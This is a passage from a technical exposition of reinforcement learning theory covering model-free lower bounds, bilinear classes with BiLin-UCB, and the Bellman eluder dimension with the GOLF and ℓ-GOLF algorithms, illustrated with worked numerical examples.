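The lower bound applies to model-free algorithms, which Sun and colleagues define as those that never observe the state itself, only the values that all the candidate functions assign to each action in that state. This definition includes Q-learning and policy gradient methods as well as OLIVE. In a small environment with a table of values, it doesn't restrict the algorithm, because the class of all possible tables includes functions that identify each state. An older definition by Strehl and colleagues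 is based on how much memory an algorithm uses, which makes sense only for small state spaces.

In the process with the secret, however, the agent can learn almost nothing from the candidate values. At the last step, all 2^d value functions agree because the models share the same reward function. They assign 1 to a state without a 2 and 0 to any other state, whether one variable is wrong or all thirty are. At earlier steps, their values show only which actions the agent has taken, which it already knows.

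To turn this into a proof, Sun and colleagues construct a second process in which a single wrong choice sets every variable to 2. The candidate values are the same in both processes, so a model-free algorithm behaves identically in both. The second process is a bandit problem with 2^d arms, only one of which gives a reward. For any model-free algorithm that uses fewer than order 2^H episodes, there is some secret for which, with probability at least 1/3, it returns a policy whose value is more than 1/2 below the best.

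The general upper bound is much weaker than this example suggests. For d = 30, L is 30,720 and d²L³HK² is about 3 × 10^18, far more than the 2^30 sequences the agent could try one by one. Even ignoring constants, logarithms and the factor of 1/ε², the bound is below 2^d only when there are more than 70 variables.

### What the comparison assumes

Sun and colleagues stress that the model-based learner starts with a stronger assumption. If a model class contains the true model, planning in each of its members yields a value-function class that contains Q⋆, but a designer can sometimes supply a class containing Q⋆ without being able to supply one containing the true model. For the kitchen robot, a correct model has to predict the distribution of the next camera image, including shadows and moved cups that have no effect on reward. Agarwal and Zhang also say that model realizability is often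 the stronger assumption, and they point to methods for block MDPs and linear MDPs that never model the full dynamics.

A stronger assumption can sometimes be met with a simpler class, because an environment's simple rules can have complicated consequences. Zhu, Huang and Russell (2023), in *On Representation Complexity of Model-based and Model-free Reinforcement Learning*, give an example with a string of n bits, where each action flips two chosen bits and only the all-zero string earns a reward. Calculating Q⋆ requires determining whether the number of ones is even, since otherwise the agent can never reach the reward. A logic circuit of fixed depth can calculate the transitions with a number of gates polynomial in n, but needs exponentially many to calculate Q⋆. In simulated robots, Zhu and colleagues also found that the transitions and rewards were consistently easier to approximate than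 Q⋆. *Rethinking Model-based, Policy-based, and Value-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) proves a larger gap for some environments, where circuits this small can represent the model but calculating Q⋆ is NP-complete.

The lower bound also depends on the choice of value functions. Sun and colleagues use the smallest class that is certain to contain Q⋆ for every secret, and show that the bound fails for a larger one. They add 3d artificial reward functions, three for each variable, which equal 1 unless that variable is −1, 1 or 2 respectively. Pairing each of them with every transition rule makes the class 3d + 1 times as large. At the last step, exactly one of each variable's three functions is 0, so the agent can determine every variable from the candidates' values and needs only a constant number of episodes.

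For d = 30, this raises the natural logarithm of N only from about 21 to 25. None of the added functions has the right rewards, and they serve only to let the learner see the state. Sun and colleagues still consider the smaller class the natural one for a comparison, because both learners then start from the same set of possible environments. Their bound leaves open whether a model-free learner could succeed under a stronger assumption about its value functions than realizability. *Bilinear Classes* gives a condition that covers both model-based and model-free learners and includes witness rank as a special case.

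## Bilinear classes: replacing the Bellman error with other tests

OLIVE discards candidates with large Bellman errors, and the model-based algorithm of Sun and colleagues discards candidates with large misfits, but the proofs for the two algorithms are nearly the same. *Bilinear Classes* sets out the two properties of a test that make such a proof work. An optimistic agent can learn efficiently with any test that has both, even if the Bellman errors do not factorise.

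### The two conditions

OLIVE uses the average Bellman error both to bound the loss of the policy it follows and to decide which candidates to discard. An upper bound on the Bellman error is enough for the first use, and a number that the agent can estimate for every candidate from one batch is enough for the second. The proof works as long as the bound and the number come from the same kind of inner product.

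The candidates may be value functions or models, provided each candidate f comes with a Q-function Q_f and a state value V_f(s), the largest Q_f(s, a) over all actions. For a model, these are the optimal values within the model. The class must contain a candidate f⋆ whose Q-function is Q⋆. Let oₕ = (rₕ, sₕ, aₕ, sₕ₊₁) be what the agent observes at step h. The candidates form a bilinear class if there are vectors Wₕ(f) and Xₕ(f) that satisfy two conditions at every step. The first concerns a candidate f on its own roll-in, where the agent follows π_f:

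|E[ Q_f(sₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − V_f(sₕ₊₁) ]| ≤ |⟨Wₕ(f) − Wₕ(f⋆), Xₕ(f)⟩|

The second concerns any candidate f on data that the agent collected with the policy of another candidate g:

|E[ ℓ_g(oₕ, f) ]| = |⟨Wₕ(f) − Wₕ(f⋆), Xₕ(g)⟩|

The agent can evaluate ℓ_g, the discrepancy function, for any f from a single observed transition, and ℓ_g may depend on g. In the second condition, the agent follows π_g before step h and draws its action at step h from an estimation policy. The estimation policy is usually either π_g itself, which makes the test "on-policy", or a uniformly random choice of action.

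Xₕ(g) replaces the roll-in vector ν from the earlier proof, and Wₕ(f) − Wₕ(f⋆) replaces ξ. Subtracting Wₕ(f⋆) ensures that the discrepancy of f⋆ averages zero under every roll-in, so accurate data never lead the agent to eliminate f⋆. The agent uses only ℓ, so the vectors only have to exist, as with Bellman rank.

Both types of Bellman rank satisfy the definition. For the Q-type, ℓ is the Bellman error on the observed transition and the test is on-policy. For the V-type, the action is random, and ℓ is K times the Bellman error if the action matches the candidate's and zero otherwise. OLIVE could not solve the linear quadratic regulator because a random continuous action never matches the candidate's. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* points out that this problem also has a low Q-type rank, so an agent can use an on-policy test instead.

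### BiLin-UCB

The algorithm for bilinear classes is BiLin-UCB. The last three letters stand for "upper confidence bound", the usual name for optimism in the study of slot-machine problems. It takes a number of rounds T, a batch size m and a limit R, and runs as follows:

1. Among the surviving candidates, the agent picks the one that predicts the most reward from the start. Call it fₜ and its greedy policy πₜ.
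2. For each step h, it collects m transitions, following πₜ before step h and the estimation policy at step h. If the test is on-policy, the same m episodes serve for all H steps. Otherwise each step needs its own m episodes.
3. For every candidate f and every step, it averages the discrepancy of f over the batch, squares the average, and adds the square to a running total for that step.
4. It discards each candidate that has a total above R² at any step, and goes back to item 1.
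5. After T rounds, it returns the best of the T policies it followed.

Jamieson's version of OLIVE is almost the same algorithm, with the Bellman error as the discrepancy. Because the totals accumulate, small errors over many rounds can eliminate a candidate even if no single batch would have.

The guarantee depends on the generalisation error ε_gen, which is the largest gap, over all candidates, between the average discrepancy in a batch and its true mean. In supervised learning, the corresponding quantity measures how far a predictor's performance on its training data can differ from its performance on new data. Suppose the gap is at most ε_gen in every batch, with probability at least 1 − δ over the whole run. With R = √T · ε_gen, the true candidate f⋆ survives all T rounds, as in Jamieson's version. If the vectors have d entries, the returned policy π satisfies

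V⋆ − V^π ≤ 6H · √T · ε_gen, with T of about 3dH · ln(1 + 3B²/ε_gen²)

where B is the greatest length of any X vector times the greatest length of any W vector. The agent uses at most mHT episodes.

The proof is the log-determinant argument from the section on OLIVE's episode bound, applied to the X vectors. The second condition keeps a surviving candidate's inner products with the earlier X vectors small. By the log-determinant argument, there is then a round in which the inner products of fₜ with its own X vectors are small too, so the first condition limits the loss.

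This reduces exploration to a problem statisticians understand much better. The size of the function class enters only through ε_gen, which for N candidates and an on-policy test is of order H·√(log(N/δ)/m). The factor of H appears because *Bilinear Classes* allows a reward of up to 1 at every step. An agent could use a neural network, provided the two conditions hold and ε_gen shrinks as the batches grow. If ε_gen shrank only like m^(−1/4), halving the loss would take about 16 times as many episodes instead of four times as many, but the total would still be polynomial.

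The general theorem gives a weaker bound than OLIVE's theorem. With V-type Bellman rank M and this reward scale, it requires on the order of M²H⁷K·log N/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, compared with M²H⁵K·log N/ε² for OLIVE. One of the two extra factors of H comes from the loose limit on squared errors, as in Jamieson's version. The other comes from collecting a separate batch for each step.

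### Infinitely many features

The vectors in the definition may have infinitely many entries. This is useful because learning guarantees often deteriorate badly when the function class only approximates Q⋆, and a richer set of features is more likely to represent Q⋆ exactly. But a bound proportional to d is then infinite. *Bilinear Classes* replaces d with the information gain, which Srinivas and colleagues had used for slot-machine problems with Gaussian processes:

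γₙ(λ) = max over x₁, …, xₙ of ln det( I + (1/λ) · Σ xᵢxᵢᵀ )

The maximum is over all choices of n vectors from the possible Xₕ(f), so it is the most that the log-determinant can grow in n rounds. Here λ is ε_gen² divided by the square of the greatest length of any W vector. The number of rounds T becomes the critical information gain, the smallest whole number k with k ≥ γₖ(λ), where γₖ is now summed over the H steps. After T rounds, the sum of the log-determinants has grown by at most 1 per round on average, so in at least one round the agent's roll-in added little new information at any step.

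For d-dimensional vectors, the critical information gain at one step is at most about 3d times a logarithm. It can also be small in infinite dimensions if the vectors have large components in only a few directions. Suppose the first coordinate of every X vector is at most 1/2 in absolute value, the second at most 1/4, the third at most 1/8, and so on. If ε_gen is 0.01 and no W vector is longer than 1, then λ = 0.0001, and the critical information gain for one step is at most 60. Coordinates beyond about the tenth are too small to matter at this accuracy.

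Short vectors are not enough for efficient learning. *Bilinear Classes* shows this with a binary tree like the one in the first section, in which a single action at a single final state earns a reward. Each state-action pair has its own feature, equal to 1 for that pair and 0 for all others. The features and weights have length 1, the transitions are deterministic, and the class is complete. But every new final action adds a perpendicular vector and increases the log-determinant by ln(1 + 1/λ), which is more than 1 when λ is below 0.58. The critical information gain is therefore at least 2^H, and any algorithm needs on the order of 2^H episodes. In contextual bandits, by contrast, bounded lengths are enough.

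### When Q⋆ and V⋆ are both linear

Suppose Q⋆ is a weighted sum of known features φ(s, a) at every step. Weisz and colleagues proved that learning can take exponentially many episodes even under this strong assumption. The Bellman error of a candidate with weights w includes the maximum of w · φ(s′, a′) over the next actions a′. This maximum is not linear in w, so the average error has no obvious factorisation. Linear Bellman completeness solves the problem by requiring the expected maximum to be linear in the current features for every candidate.

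*Bilinear Classes* found a different solution, which does not require completeness. Suppose the designer also knows features ψ(s) of states such that the optimal state value V⋆ is linear in them:

Q⋆ₕ(s, a) = w⋆ₕ · φ(s, a) and V⋆ₕ(s) = θ⋆ₕ · ψ(s)

A candidate now consists of two weight vectors per step, wₕ and θₕ. The agent keeps only candidates whose two predictions agree, so that the largest wₕ · φ(s, a) over all actions equals θₕ · ψ(s) in every state. It can check this without data because it knows both sets of features. The true weights satisfy this condition because V⋆ is by definition the maximum of Q⋆ over actions.

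The discrepancy is the ordinary Bellman error on an observed transition, and the test is on-policy:

ℓ(oₕ, f) = wₕ · φ(sₕ, aₕ) − rₕ − θₕ₊₁ · ψ(sₕ₊₁)

The reward is the only unknown here, and the Bellman equation for Q⋆ eliminates it. On average, rₕ equals w⋆ₕ · φ(sₕ, aₕ) − θ⋆ₕ₊₁ · ψ(sₕ₊₁). Substituting this gives

E[ℓ(oₕ, f)] = (wₕ − w⋆ₕ) · E[φ(sₕ, aₕ)] − (θₕ₊₁ − θ⋆ₕ₊₁) · E[ψ(sₕ₊₁)]

The differences in weights depend only on the candidate, and the average features depend only on the roll-in policy. Joining the two lists of weights into one vector W, and the averages of φ and −ψ into one vector X, gives the required inner product. Both vectors have dimension d, the total number of features. When the roll-in policy is f's own, the discrepancy equals f's average Bellman error, so the first condition holds with equality.

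We can check this on the commuter's overoptimistic candidate, using one feature for each state and one for each state-action pair. The candidate values walking to the bus stop at 0.95, but the true value is 0.75. It values both bus-stop states at 1, but their true values are 0.9 and 0.6. If the roll-in policy walks to the bus stop, the formula gives 0.2 − (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) = −0.05, the same error as before.

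The derivation doesn't require the transitions or rewards to be simple. For example, suppose there are four actions, and the designer can sort the states into 50 groups so that all states in a group have the same optimal value for each action. Two states in the same group may still lead to entirely different states. Q⋆ is then linear in 200 features, one per group and action, and V⋆ is linear in 50 features, one per group. The total is 250 features, however many states there are.

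The derivation also shows that the Q-type Bellman rank is at most d. BiLin-UCB needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, up to logarithmic factors, or d³H⁴/ε² if the total reward is at most 1. Two factors of d come from the dimension of the vectors, and the third comes from the logarithm of the covering number. The bound does not depend on the number of states or actions. However, it covers only the number of episodes, and finding the most optimistic candidate can be computationally intractable.

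*Bilinear Classes* introduces another case, low occupancy complexity, which allows any realizable function class. The probability that π_g reaches a given state and action at step h must be an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one depending on g and the other on the state and action. The agent does not need to know either vector. Under this condition, the average Bellman error under π_g is also an inner product of two d-dimensional vectors, one of which depends only on g.

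### Tests for models

In a linear mixture model, the Bellman error does not factorise but another discrepancy does. Suppose the designer has d simulators of a robot, and the true transition probabilities are an unknown weighted average of the simulators' probabilities, with weights θ⋆. Each candidate f is a list of weights θ. For simplicity, suppose the rewards are known. (*Bilinear Classes* also lets them depend on θ⋆.)

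On data from π_g, the average Bellman error of f is the inner product of θ − θ⋆ with the values that V_f gives, on average, to the next states in each simulator. Both vectors depend on f, so this is not a valid factorisation. The remedy is to replace V_f with V_g, the value function of the candidate that the agent followed:

ℓ_g(oₕ, f) = Σᵢ θᵢ · Eᵢ[V_g(s′)] − V_g(sₕ₊₁)

Here Eᵢ averages over the next states that simulator i predicts after sₕ and aₕ. The second vector now depends only on g, and the dimension is d. When f = g, the mean discrepancy equals the average Bellman error, as the first condition requires.

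For example, suppose the true weights are 0.7 on a dry-floor simulator and 0.3 on a slippery-floor simulator, and the average of V_g at the next state is 0.9 in the dry simulator and 0.5 in the slippery one. A candidate with equal weights predicts an average of 0.70, but the agent observes an average of 0.78. The mean discrepancy of −0.08 equals (0.5 − 0.7) × 0.9 + (0.5 − 0.3) × 0.5. BiLin-UCB again needs on the order of d³H⁶/ε² episodes, compared with d²H²/ε² for a specialised algorithm by Modi and colleagues.

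Witness rank requires a slightly broader definition because its misfit is a maximum over test functions. The discrepancy is the average the model predicts for a test function minus the function's observed value, weighted to account for the random action. The first condition now allows the Bellman error to be up to 1/κ times the inner product, and the second requires the largest mean discrepancy over all test functions to be at least the inner product. Sun and colleagues use these two inequalities to bound their matrix A.

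The broader definition also covers robots and other systems whose next state is a linear function of d known features plus Gaussian noise. The rewards can be arbitrary, so Q⋆ may be too complicated for any manageable class of value functions. Here the discrepancy is the squared distance between the predicted and actual next states, minus the part due to noise, which can be subtracted because the model assumes that the noise variance is known. The Bellman error is at most a constant times H/σ times the square root of the mean discrepancy, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise.

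*An Improved Model-Free Decision-Estimation Coefficient with Applications in Adversarial MDPs* (2025) uses a later variant of bilinear classes for adversarial environments, in which the discrepancy function also takes a reward function as input.

### Learnable problems outside the class

The definition excludes some problems that an agent can learn efficiently. Known algorithms need only polynomially many episodes when Q⋆ is linear, the transitions are nearly deterministic and the best action is clearly better than the others, but *Bilinear Classes* does not cover this case. It also leaves out a variant of the grouping example in which the designer groups state-action pairs with the same Q⋆ value, instead of whole states. This grouping gives linear features for Q⋆ but not for V⋆.

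In other cases the definition applies but gives a poor bound. A generalised linear function passes a weighted sum of features through a fixed increasing curve, such as an S-shaped curve that keeps predictions between 0 and 1. Even if the class is complete, the curve prevents the average Bellman error from factorising. The broader definition gets around this by using differences between candidates as test functions. One of these differences equals the candidate's own Bellman error, so multiplying the two gives a squared error. The slope of the curve is bounded above and below, so the mean of this square is at least a constant times

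E[ ((wₕ − Tₕ(wₕ₊₁)) · φ(sₕ, aₕ))² ]

where Tₕ(wₕ₊₁) is the list of weights after one step of the Bellman equation. Expanding the square gives an inner product, but its vectors contain products of pairs of features and so have d² entries. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* states that the effective dimension in this framework is at least of order d², up to logarithmic factors, whereas its own measure is of order d. With 100 features, that is the difference between 10,000 and 100.

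The difference arises because information gain requires a linear structure in some feature space, and the eluder dimension does not. The eluder dimension is the length of the longest sequence of points in which a function's value at each point is still uncertain given its values at all earlier points. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* proves that a class with a low effective dimension, essentially its critical information gain, always has a low eluder dimension, but the converse need not hold. Bilinear classes therefore do not cover every problem with a low eluder dimension. *Bilinear Classes* says that few function classes are known to have a low eluder dimension apart from linear functions and increasing transformations of them, and its framework covers both. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* does not cover every bilinear class either, because it measures only the Bellman error and so cannot use the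 tests for models.

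## Bellman eluder dimension and the GOLF algorithm

The eluder dimension counts how many times a prediction that fits all earlier observations can still be wrong about the next one. *Bellman Eluder Dimension*, by Jin, Liu and Miryoosefi, applies this count to Bellman errors. The resulting measure is small whenever the Bellman rank is small, and also in some problems where the Bellman rank is large. Their algorithm, GOLF, needs fewer episodes than OLIVE but assumes completeness.

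### When earlier observations settle a new one

Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013), for problems with a single step. A point x is independent of earlier points x₁, …, xₙ at scale ε if two functions in the class nearly agree on the earlier points but disagree at x:

√( Σᵢ (g₁(xᵢ) − g₂(xᵢ))² ) ≤ ε, but g₁(x) − g₂(x) > ε

The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence of points such that, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every point is ε′-independent of its predecessors. The name refers to an imaginary opponent, the eluder, who tries to keep choosing points that the agent does not yet understand.

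Suppose a prize is hidden in one of ten boxes, and the class has ten functions, each equal to 1 at a different box and 0 at the others. If every box opened so far was empty and at least two remain closed, two functions agree on everything the agent has seen but disagree about the next box. After nine empty boxes, the agent knows the prize is in the tenth, so the eluder dimension is 9. With a million boxes, it is 999,999. Predicting the contents of randomly chosen boxes is easier, because "empty" is right 999,999 times in a million. The Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension, the usual measure for such prediction problems, is 1 however many boxes there are, so it cannot be used to determine how long the search for the prize will take.

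Suppose the candidates are the lines f(x) = θx, where the slope θ and the points x both lie between 0 and 1. One exact observation at any nonzero x would determine θ, but at scale 0.1 a sequence of independent points can have length eight. Two lines whose slopes differ by Δ disagree by Δ·x at x, so a new point is independent only if its square exceeds the sum of the squares of all earlier points. The first point has to be above 0.1, and from the third point on, the smallest permissible square doubles each time, so a ninth point would have to be greater than 1. At scale 0.01 the maximum is 15 points.

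For weighted sums of d features, the dimension is at most of order d·log(1/ε). If an increasing function is applied to the sum, the bound also grows with the square of the ratio between the function's largest and smallest slopes. The dimension can be very large outside these families, and *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* notes that it is exponential even for a single ReLU neuron.

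### From points to distributions

An agent that never sees the same image twice cannot measure a function's value at a single state, but it can estimate an average over all the states that a policy reaches. Jin and his co-authors therefore replace the points with probability distributions. A distribution μ is independent of μ₁, …, μₙ at scale ε if some function g in the class satisfies

√( Σᵢ (E_μᵢ[g])² ) ≤ ε, but |E_μ[g]| > ε

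The distributional eluder dimension is again the length of the longest independent sequence. The original eluder dimension is the special case in which each distribution puts all its probability on one point and g is the difference between two members of the class.

The Bellman eluder dimension, written D below, is the maximum over the H steps of the distributional eluder dimension of the Bellman residuals. The residual of a candidate f at step h is fₕ − Tₕfₕ₊₁, where Tₕ applies one step of the Bellman equation to fₕ₊₁. The residual's average under a roll-in policy is the Q-type average Bellman error.

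The distributions in the definition can be either those that the candidates' greedy policies produce at step h or those concentrated on single state-action pairs. A problem counts as having a low dimension if D is small for at least one of these choices. There is also a V-type version, in which the residual depends only on the state because the candidate's greedy policy determines the action.

In the earlier task with states A and B, roll-in policies produce only two distributions at step 2, one for each state. The four candidates have errors of up to 0.6 in A and 0.2 in B, and none has errors in both. At any scale below 0.2, the sequence A, B is independent because f₃ has an error in B but none in A. A repeated state is not independent of the earlier ones, so the dimension is 2, the same as the Bellman rank. At a scale of 0.3, the dimension drops to 1 because no error in B exceeds that scale,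 while the Bellman rank stays at 2 because it does not depend on the size of the errors.

### Two ways to a low dimension

Suppose the Bellman rank is M, with norm parameter ζ. The log-determinant argument from the section on OLIVE's episode bound then limits the length of an independent sequence, because each new roll-in in it multiplies the determinant by at least 3/2. The result is

D ≤ order of 1 + M · log(1 + ζ/ε)

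where D refers to the distributions that greedy policies produce. The same bound connects the V-type rank with the V-type dimension.

When the class is complete, a low eluder dimension implies a low D. Completeness makes Tₕfₕ₊₁ one of the candidate functions for step h, so every Bellman residual is a difference between two members of the class. The eluder dimension limits how many times such a difference can be small on the earlier state-action pairs but large on the next. So D is at most the largest eluder dimension of the class at any step, when each distribution is a single state-action pair.

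D can be small even when the Q-type Bellman rank and the eluder dimension are both large. Suppose a problem has a single step with m buttons, none of which ever gives a reward, and candidate j predicts 1 for button j and 1/2 for every other button. The Q-type Bellman rank is m, since the error matrix has 1 on the diagonal and 1/2 elsewhere. The eluder dimension is at least m − 1, since candidates j and j + 1 agree on the first j − 1 buttons and disagree on button j. But D is at most 5 for any m, because every candidate is wrong by at least 1/2 about every button, so its errors on a few earlier buttons add up to more than any error it can make on a new one. All of this remains true if Q⋆ is added to the class, and a single press of any button then rules out every other candidate.

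A more useful example is the kernel reactive partially observed problem. Its hidden state might be a robot's exact position, which can take infinitely many values. The transition probabilities between hidden states are inner products of feature vectors that may have infinitely many entries, and the optimal values depend only on the current observation and action. The Bellman rank can be arbitrarily large because the vectors are infinite, and so can the eluder dimension, because the problem's definition does not restrict the function class. The V-type Bellman eluder dimension is still small if the average feature vectors under different policies lie close to a low-dimensional space. The V-type version of OLIVE can therefore learn such a problem in polynomially many episodes if the function class is realizable.

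### How GOLF works

GOLF stands for Global Optimism based on Local Fitting. It runs as follows:

1. Among the surviving candidates, the agent picks the one with the highest predicted start value and follows its greedy policy for one episode.
2. It keeps a separate dataset for each of the H steps and adds the new transition at each step to the dataset for that step.
3. For every candidate f and every step h, it adds up the squared differences over the whole dataset:
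   Lₕ(fₕ, fₕ₊₁) = Σ ( fₕ(s, a) − r − max over a′ of fₕ₊₁(s′, a′) )²
4. It finds the function g that best fits the same targets, which is the one with the smallest Lₕ(g, fₕ₊₁). The candidate survives if, at every step, Lₕ(fₕ, fₕ₊₁) is at most β above this minimum.
5. It returns to item 1. After T episodes, it picks one of the T policies at random and returns it.

The tolerance β is a constant times log(N·T·H/δ), where N is the number of candidate functions, or the covering number if the class is infinite. Because β hardly grows as data accumulate, the test allows less and less average loss per episode.

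GOLF runs one episode at a time and keeps all its data, whereas OLIVE runs a batch of episodes between eliminations and then discards the batch. GOLF also reassesses the entire function class after each episode, so a candidate that failed earlier can return if later data support it.

The fits in item 4 come from fitted Q-iteration, the classic regression version of the backward calculation, which keeps only the best fit at each step. GOLF also accepts every function that fits almost as well, so it can choose an optimistic one. It extends ELEANOR, an earlier algorithm by Zanette and colleagues, from linear functions to arbitrary function classes.

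### Subtracting the variance

OLIVE avoids squared differences because they count randomness as error. On average,

E[ (fₕ(s, a) − r − V_f(s′))² ] = (fₕ(s, a) − Tₕfₕ₊₁(s, a))² + Var[ r + V_f(s′) ]

where V_f(s′) is the value that f assigns to the best action in state s′. The first term on the right is the squared Bellman error. As *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) points out, the variance term disappears when transitions are deterministic, but not otherwise.

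The variance is a problem because it depends on the candidate f. When the commuter walks to the bus stop, Q⋆ predicts 0.75, and the next state is worth 0.9 or 0.6. The squared difference is 0.0225 either way, although Q⋆ is correct. Another candidate predicts 0.85 for walking there and values both bus-stop states at 0.75. It has a Bellman error of 0.1, but its squared difference is only 0.01. A test that kept the candidates with the smallest squared loss at this step would keep the wrong one. The problem remains even with unlimited data, as *When is Realizability Sufficient for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) explains, because minimising the squared loss still trades off Bellman error against variance.

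GOLF removes the variance of the targets by subtracting the loss of the best fit from each candidate's loss. The targets for Q⋆ are 0.9 half the time and 0.6 otherwise, so the best single prediction is 0.75. Its loss is 0.0225, the same as that of Q⋆, so the excess loss of Q⋆ is zero. For the other candidate, the target is always 0.75, so the best fit has no loss and the candidate's excess loss is 0.01 per trip. If β is 20, this candidate fails GOLF's test at this step after about 2,000 trips.

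For any f, the function that best fits its targets is Tₕfₕ₊₁, whose expected loss is the variance. GOLF can subtract this loss only if the class of functions it fits over contains Tₕfₕ₊₁ or a close approximation to it, which completeness guarantees.

Without completeness, GOLF may subtract too much from a candidate's loss. Suppose the class contains only Q⋆ and the commuter's overoptimistic candidate, which values walking to the bus stop at 0.95 and waiting there at 1. The candidate's target at step 1 is always 1, and the class can predict only 0.75, from Q⋆, or 0.95, from the candidate itself. The candidate's own prediction is closer, so its excess loss is zero even though it misses the target by 0.05. Q⋆ still survives, because no other function can fit its targets better in the long run. Realizability is therefore enough to keep GOLF optimistic, but completeness is needed to guarantee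 that it rejects the wrong candidates.

The designer can supply a separate auxiliary class for the fits in item 4. Completeness then requires only that applying one step of the Bellman equation to any candidate give a function in the auxiliary class. This softens the objection that adding a function can destroy completeness, since enlarging the auxiliary class never does. However, N must then count the auxiliary functions too.

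### From squared errors to regret

Random variation in the losses could still mislead the agent, but the variance of an excess loss is at most 36 times its mean, so a candidate with a small Bellman error also has an excess loss with little noise. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, Q⋆ is never eliminated, and the squared Bellman errors of any surviving candidate, summed over all past roll-ins, stay below a limit β′, which is a constant times β.

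Because Q⋆ survives, the loss in each episode is at most the sum of the followed candidate's errors on its own roll-in, as in the analysis of OLIVE. D limits how often a candidate with small errors on past roll-ins can have large errors on new ones.

Call an episode bad if the followed candidate's error at step h exceeds ε. If the new roll-in depends on some group of earlier roll-ins, meaning that it is not independent of them, the candidate's squared errors over that group must add up to more than ε². The total is at most β′, so the new roll-in can depend on at most β′/ε² separate groups. Now set up slightly more groups than that and sort the roll-ins of the bad episodes into them, placing each one in a group of which it is independent. Such a group always exists, and none can ever have more than D members. The number of bad episodes at step h is therefore at most

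(β′/ε² + 1) · D

For D = 100, β′ = 20 and ε = 0.1, this is about 200,000. Russo and Van Roy gave the original version of this argument, which applies to points.

Adding up the errors at all levels of ε gives at most about √(D·β′·T) per step. Over H steps, GOLF's regret is of order

H · √(D · T · log N)

up to logarithmic factors. A policy picked at random from the T episodes is within a constant times ε of the best, with probability at least 1/2, after about H²·D·log N/ε² episodes. Neither bound contains the number of states or actions.

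For linear functions with d features, D and log N are both about d, so GOLF's regret is of order H·d·√T, which matches the best known rate. For classes with eluder dimension d_E, its regret grows with √d_E. An earlier algorithm by Wang and colleagues has regret proportional to d_E and needs a stronger form of completeness, in which applying one step of the Bellman equation to any function, even one outside the class, must give a member of the class.

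### GOLF or OLIVE

The Bellman eluder dimension D also simplifies the analysis of OLIVE by replacing the ellipsoid argument with a shorter one. Suppose OLIVE eliminates candidates at step h in several rounds. The candidate it follows in each round survived the earlier rounds, so its Bellman errors under their roll-in distributions are small. The elimination threshold is smaller by a factor of √D than the error that triggers a new round, so the squares of even D earlier errors sum to less than the square of the new error. The roll-in distributions therefore form an independent sequence, which means there are at most D such rounds at each step and about D·H in total.

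| | OLIVE | GOLF |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions about the class | Realizability | Realizability and completeness |
| Test | Average Bellman error at one step | Excess squared loss at every step |
| Data for each test | One new batch | All episodes so far |
| Distributions to which D may refer | Roll-ins only | Roll-ins or single state-action pairs |
| Episodes, Q-type | H³D² · log N/ε² | H²D · log N/ε² |
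| Episodes, V-type | H³D²K · log N/ε² | H³DK · log N/ε² |
| Regret, Q-type | No bound of order √T | H · √(D · T · log N) |

GOLF saves a factor of H·D in the Q-type case because it uses each episode in the tests at all H steps and in all later rounds. With H = 30 and D = 100, this factor is 3,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. The V-type version must take a random action at the tested step, so it needs a separate episode for each step and does not save the factor of H.

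A low eluder dimension guarantees only that D is small for single state-action pairs. GOLF can learn under this condition because it sums squared errors, so positive and negative errors cannot cancel. OLIVE lacks this guarantee because it needs D to be small for roll-in distributions.

*Bellman Eluder Dimension* gives no regret bound for V-type GOLF, because the random actions keep reducing the reward. AVE, the algorithm of Dong and colleagues, overcomes this problem when the V-type Bellman rank is low. *Bellman Eluder Dimension* leaves open whether AVE's techniques extend to problems with low V-type Bellman eluder dimension.

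GOLF is clearly better when the designer has good reason to believe that completeness holds, as with linear MDPs. With an arbitrary neural network and no good reason to believe in completeness, OLIVE's guarantee is safer, because GOLF may keep following a wrong candidate whose error never shows up in the data.

### When the best policy costs almost nothing

Later work applies the Bellman eluder dimension to other settings, including learning from human feedback in *Thompson Sampling in Online RLHF with General Function Approximation* (2025). Two extensions change GOLF itself.

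GOLF's regret bound is the same whether the task is easy or hard. In *Eluder dimension*, Bakhtiari, Ayoub and colleagues (2026) sought a bound that shrinks when the best policy is nearly perfect. They count costs instead of rewards, totaling at most 1 per episode. If v⋆ is the best policy's expected cost, the regret should be proportional to √(v⋆·T) instead of √T. For v⋆ = 0.01, the bound would be ten times smaller.

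The squared loss cannot achieve this because it penalizes an error of 0.01 equally whatever the true value is. Predicting a cost of 0.02 when the true cost is 0.01 is a much more serious mistake than predicting 0.51 when it is 0.50. A suitable measure is (p − q)²/(p + q), which is about 34 times larger for the first pair than for the second. The new algorithm, ℓ-GOLF, follows GOLF's procedure but replaces the squared loss with a loss ℓ that is sensitive to errors near zero, such as the log-loss.

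The eluder dimension is a further obstacle. Suppose a sigmoid turns a weighted sum between −S and S into a predicted cost. The best cost can then be as low as about e^(−S), but the sigmoid is almost flat there, and earlier bounds of this kind contain a factor of order e^S that cancels the benefit of the low cost. Bakhtiari and colleagues prove that the ordinary eluder dimension of the losses can grow exponentially with S if the number of features grows too, which rules out a bound that is polynomial in S. However, the exponent in their lower bound is only S/4300, so the bound doubles only when S increases by about 3,000 and is much too small to cancel a factor of e^(−S).

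Their solution is to localise the dimension, which means considering only sequences at scales between ε and some upper limit σ. Only functions that are already close to the truth on the earlier points then matter. If σ is small enough, the localised dimension of a model with d features is of order d·log(1/ε), with no factor of e^S. The regret of ℓ-GOLF is of order

√(H · v⋆ · T · D_σ · β)

up to logarithmic factors, where D_σ is the sum of the localised dimensions over the H steps. The bound also has additional terms that grow at most logarithmically with T for typical classes. They include the cost of the episodes before the candidates are close to the truth. This cost can still be large. In the single-step logistic problem it contains a factor of e^S, or about 22,000 for S = 10, but the agent pays it only once.

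The localisation is used only in the proof, so the agent does not need to know σ. For single-step problems, Faury and colleagues had used a warm-up phase in which the agent takes the most informative actions before it starts optimising. An agent in a longer task cannot do this because it cannot go directly to any state it chooses. ℓ-GOLF still needs realizability and completeness, so the gain comes entirely from the choice of loss and the finer analysis.

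### When the environment may change

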